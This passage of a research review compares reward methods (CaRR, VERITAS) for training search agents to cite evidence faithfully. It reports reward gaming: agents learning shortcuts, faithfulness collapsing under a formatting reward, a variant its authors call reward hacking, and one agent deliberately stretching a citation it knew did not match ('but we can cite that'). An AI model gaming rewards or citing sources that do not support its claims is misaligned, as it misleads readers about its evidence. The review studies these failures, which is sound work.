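Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 puzzles, then tested them on four sets of difficult search questions. The agents could process up to 64,000 tokens during training, and they were also tested with a limit of 128,000. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Training | 4B, 64,000 tokens | 4B, 128,000 tokens | 30B, 64,000 tokens | 30B, 128,000 tokens |
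|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Reward for correct answers | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Reward for correct answers and connected evidence | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

At the longer limit, agents rewarded only for correct answers did slightly worse than before training. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts like the one in the road puzzle. Checking only the last few clues often works within a short limit, but on harder questions it makes poor use of the longer one.

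CaRR also improved the evidence. On a set of questions that all the 30B agents had answered correctly, the agent rewarded only for correct answers connected an average of 4.0 of 10.1 facts to its answer and cited 3.5 pages. The agent trained with CaRR connected 5.2 facts and cited 4.3 pages. Even with CaRR, about half of the facts had no complete chain of evidence.

The researchers also trained the 4B model on altered versions of the reward. The averages below use the 128,000-token limit.

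| Version of the reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full version, with 30% of the weight on evidence | 36.6% |
| 10% of the weight on evidence | 30.8% |
| 50% of the weight on evidence | 32.4% |
| No separate check for names | 34.3% |
| No check for connections to the answer | 31.9% |
| Credit for evidence even when the answer is wrong | 27.1% |

Without the connection check, agents learned to find things that matched single facts but had nothing to do with the answer, much like Bing Chat's well-cited statement about mutation in an answer about society. Giving credit for evidence in wrong answers did more harm, leaving the model below its starting point of 30.3%. The researchers explain that when few responses in a group are correct, a well-cited wrong one can score above average, so training reinforces it.

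The connection check doesn't prevent every stretched citation. In one test, a clue described a spy who had blown his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers, but the agent found an article in which an old acquaintance had recognized him in Shanghai. The agent noted the mismatch in its reasoning, then wrote "but we can cite that". Its final answer was correct, and the researchers present the response as an example of rigorous verification. They also manually checked 164 verdicts by the judge model on whether cited pages supported a fact, and found 95.1% of them correct.

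The 30B agent trained with CaRR also wrote better reports on *DeepResearch Bench*. Its quality score was 42.0, compared with 39.3 for the agent rewarded only for correct answers and 37.5 before reinforcement learning. The insight score rose most, from 28.9 before training to 35.9 after. So training agents to support facts with citations does not necessarily make their reports less insightful, at least when a model scores them.

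The researchers did not give the benchmark's citation accuracy for these reports, which would have shown whether better citations and better writing went together. They also did not report how much the agents copied, how long their responses were or whether readers found them more useful. CaRR also relies on puzzles whose requirements are part of the question. The researchers acknowledge that a request for a report on a new technology has no such list of requirements.

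### Faithful reasoning before the answer

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, rewarded an earlier step, the reasoning an agent writes between searches. In addition to the reward for a correct answer, their method, VERITAS, gives up to two small rewards, one for reasoning that properly uses the text the agent has just retrieved and one for an answer that follows from the reasoning before it.

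They built on Search-R1, an agent that other researchers had trained by rewarding correct short answers. The table gives averages over seven question sets for versions without the second reward. Faithful use means that the reasoning after a search draws on the retrieved text and is consistent with it.

| Training | Correct answers | Faithful use of retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
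| Correct answers and correct formatting | 43.6% | 36.3% |
| Correct answers and faithful use from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Correct answers, with faithful use added later | 44.7% | 69.7% |

The second row shows that faithfulness can collapse while correctness stays the same. When rewarded for formatting, the agent often moved on to the next search without discussing what it had found.

Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding faithfulness doesn't trade off with performance, but their comparison of schedules shows a small trade-off. Starting the faithfulness reward later lowered faithfulness by 6.9 points and raised correctness by 1.4, and they describe the early version as a kind of reward hacking. The early version was still about as accurate as the agent without any faithfulness reward, so these results show no loss of accuracy from the reward itself.

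The faithfulness scores may be too high because the model that measured them also supplied the reward during training. One of the researchers judged 100 examples and agreed with the model on 91.

VERITAS might also encourage copying that readers never see, because reasoning that repeats a retrieved passage would probably count as faithful. The second reward checks whether the answer's words appear in the reasoning before it, so it can reject a valid paraphrase or inference. This hardly matters when the answer is a single name, but in a report it would favor repetition. The paper's main results don't cover copying, the length of the reasoning or readers' opinions, and the faithfulness rewards don't involve citations.

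### Citations that follow the words

A citation can support a sentence even if the model didn't rely on the cited source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily they could move a citation by changing another passage. They studied three similar agents, Search-R1, ReSearch, and R-Search, and the model all three were trained from, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

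The researchers gave each model five passages and asked it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences into a passage that sentence didn't cite, and ran the model again. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

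The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| Questions with a list of answers | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID, based on Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth, based on web text | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

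None of the agents was detectably better than the original model. R-Search was worse on RAGTruth by 3.0 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8), and no other difference was statistically significant. According to Khan and Bhuyan, the tests were large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so smaller changes could have gone unnoticed. For Search-R1 on the list questions, the interval is −0.5 to 9.7 points, so a considerable increase is possible.

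These results can't show what a citation reward does, because none of the three agents was trained with one. Search-R1 and ReSearch were rewarded for correct final answers, and R-Search also received credit for steps in its search. Attaching the wrong citation to a correct answer did not reduce an agent's reward. The researchers also turned off the agents' ability to search, so that the three agents and the original model would have the same evidence. An agent that normally looks for more information may behave differently when it can't. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the list questions, compared with 37% for the original model.

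Khan and Bhuyan treat a moved citation in this test as a sign that the model answers first and looks for a source afterwards. But they acknowledge that the altered passage now contains some of the sentence's words, so a model could also cite it simply because it follows the instruction to answer from the passages.

Either way, a few matching words can attract a citation. This could make synthesized sentences harder to cite correctly, since they share fewer words with their sources. The experiment doesn't test that, because the researchers discarded any answer in which a sentence didn't have exactly one citation. The results therefore exclude sentences that need more than one source, such as the "No" in the film answer.

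Khan and Bhuyan suggest turning their test into a training penalty for citations that move to the altered passage. This would address a problem that support checks miss, but it might also favor copying. A copied sentence would still match its source far better than a passage with four added words, so its citation would probably move less often than a loose paraphrase's. Anyone who tries the penalty should also measure copy share.

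### Testing the trade-off in agents

To find out whether the single-answer results apply to agents, researchers would have to train the same model with different rewards and have each version write reports on the same subjects. One reward could measure only whether answers are correct, another could work like CaRR, and a third could check every sentence against its cited pages. If the version trained with the third reward copied more from its sources and readers found its reports less useful, that would be the clearest sign that the trade-off extends to agents.

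Each version of the agent should write two reports per subject, one from sources it finds itself and one from a fixed collection. An agent rewarded for supported sentences might learn to look for pages with simple, easily cited statements and to avoid questions on which sources disagree. Its wording might not change, so copy share alone would not detect this. If its reports became less useful only when it chose its own sources, the problem would lie in its search rather than its writing.

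Copying is also harder to define for an agent. Shi and colleagues' system extracts short notes from web pages and writes each section of the report from them. A sentence could repeat a note word for word but share little wording with the original page, so researchers would need to compare the report with both the notes and the pages. They would also need to check support against the original pages, because Mody found that answers could look well supported by a summary that was itself hard to trace to its sources.

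Scoring should include uncited statements, length and coverage, and should allow a conclusion to be supported by several pages together. The people who asked for the reports should rate them, and researchers could later check whether the reports led to good decisions.
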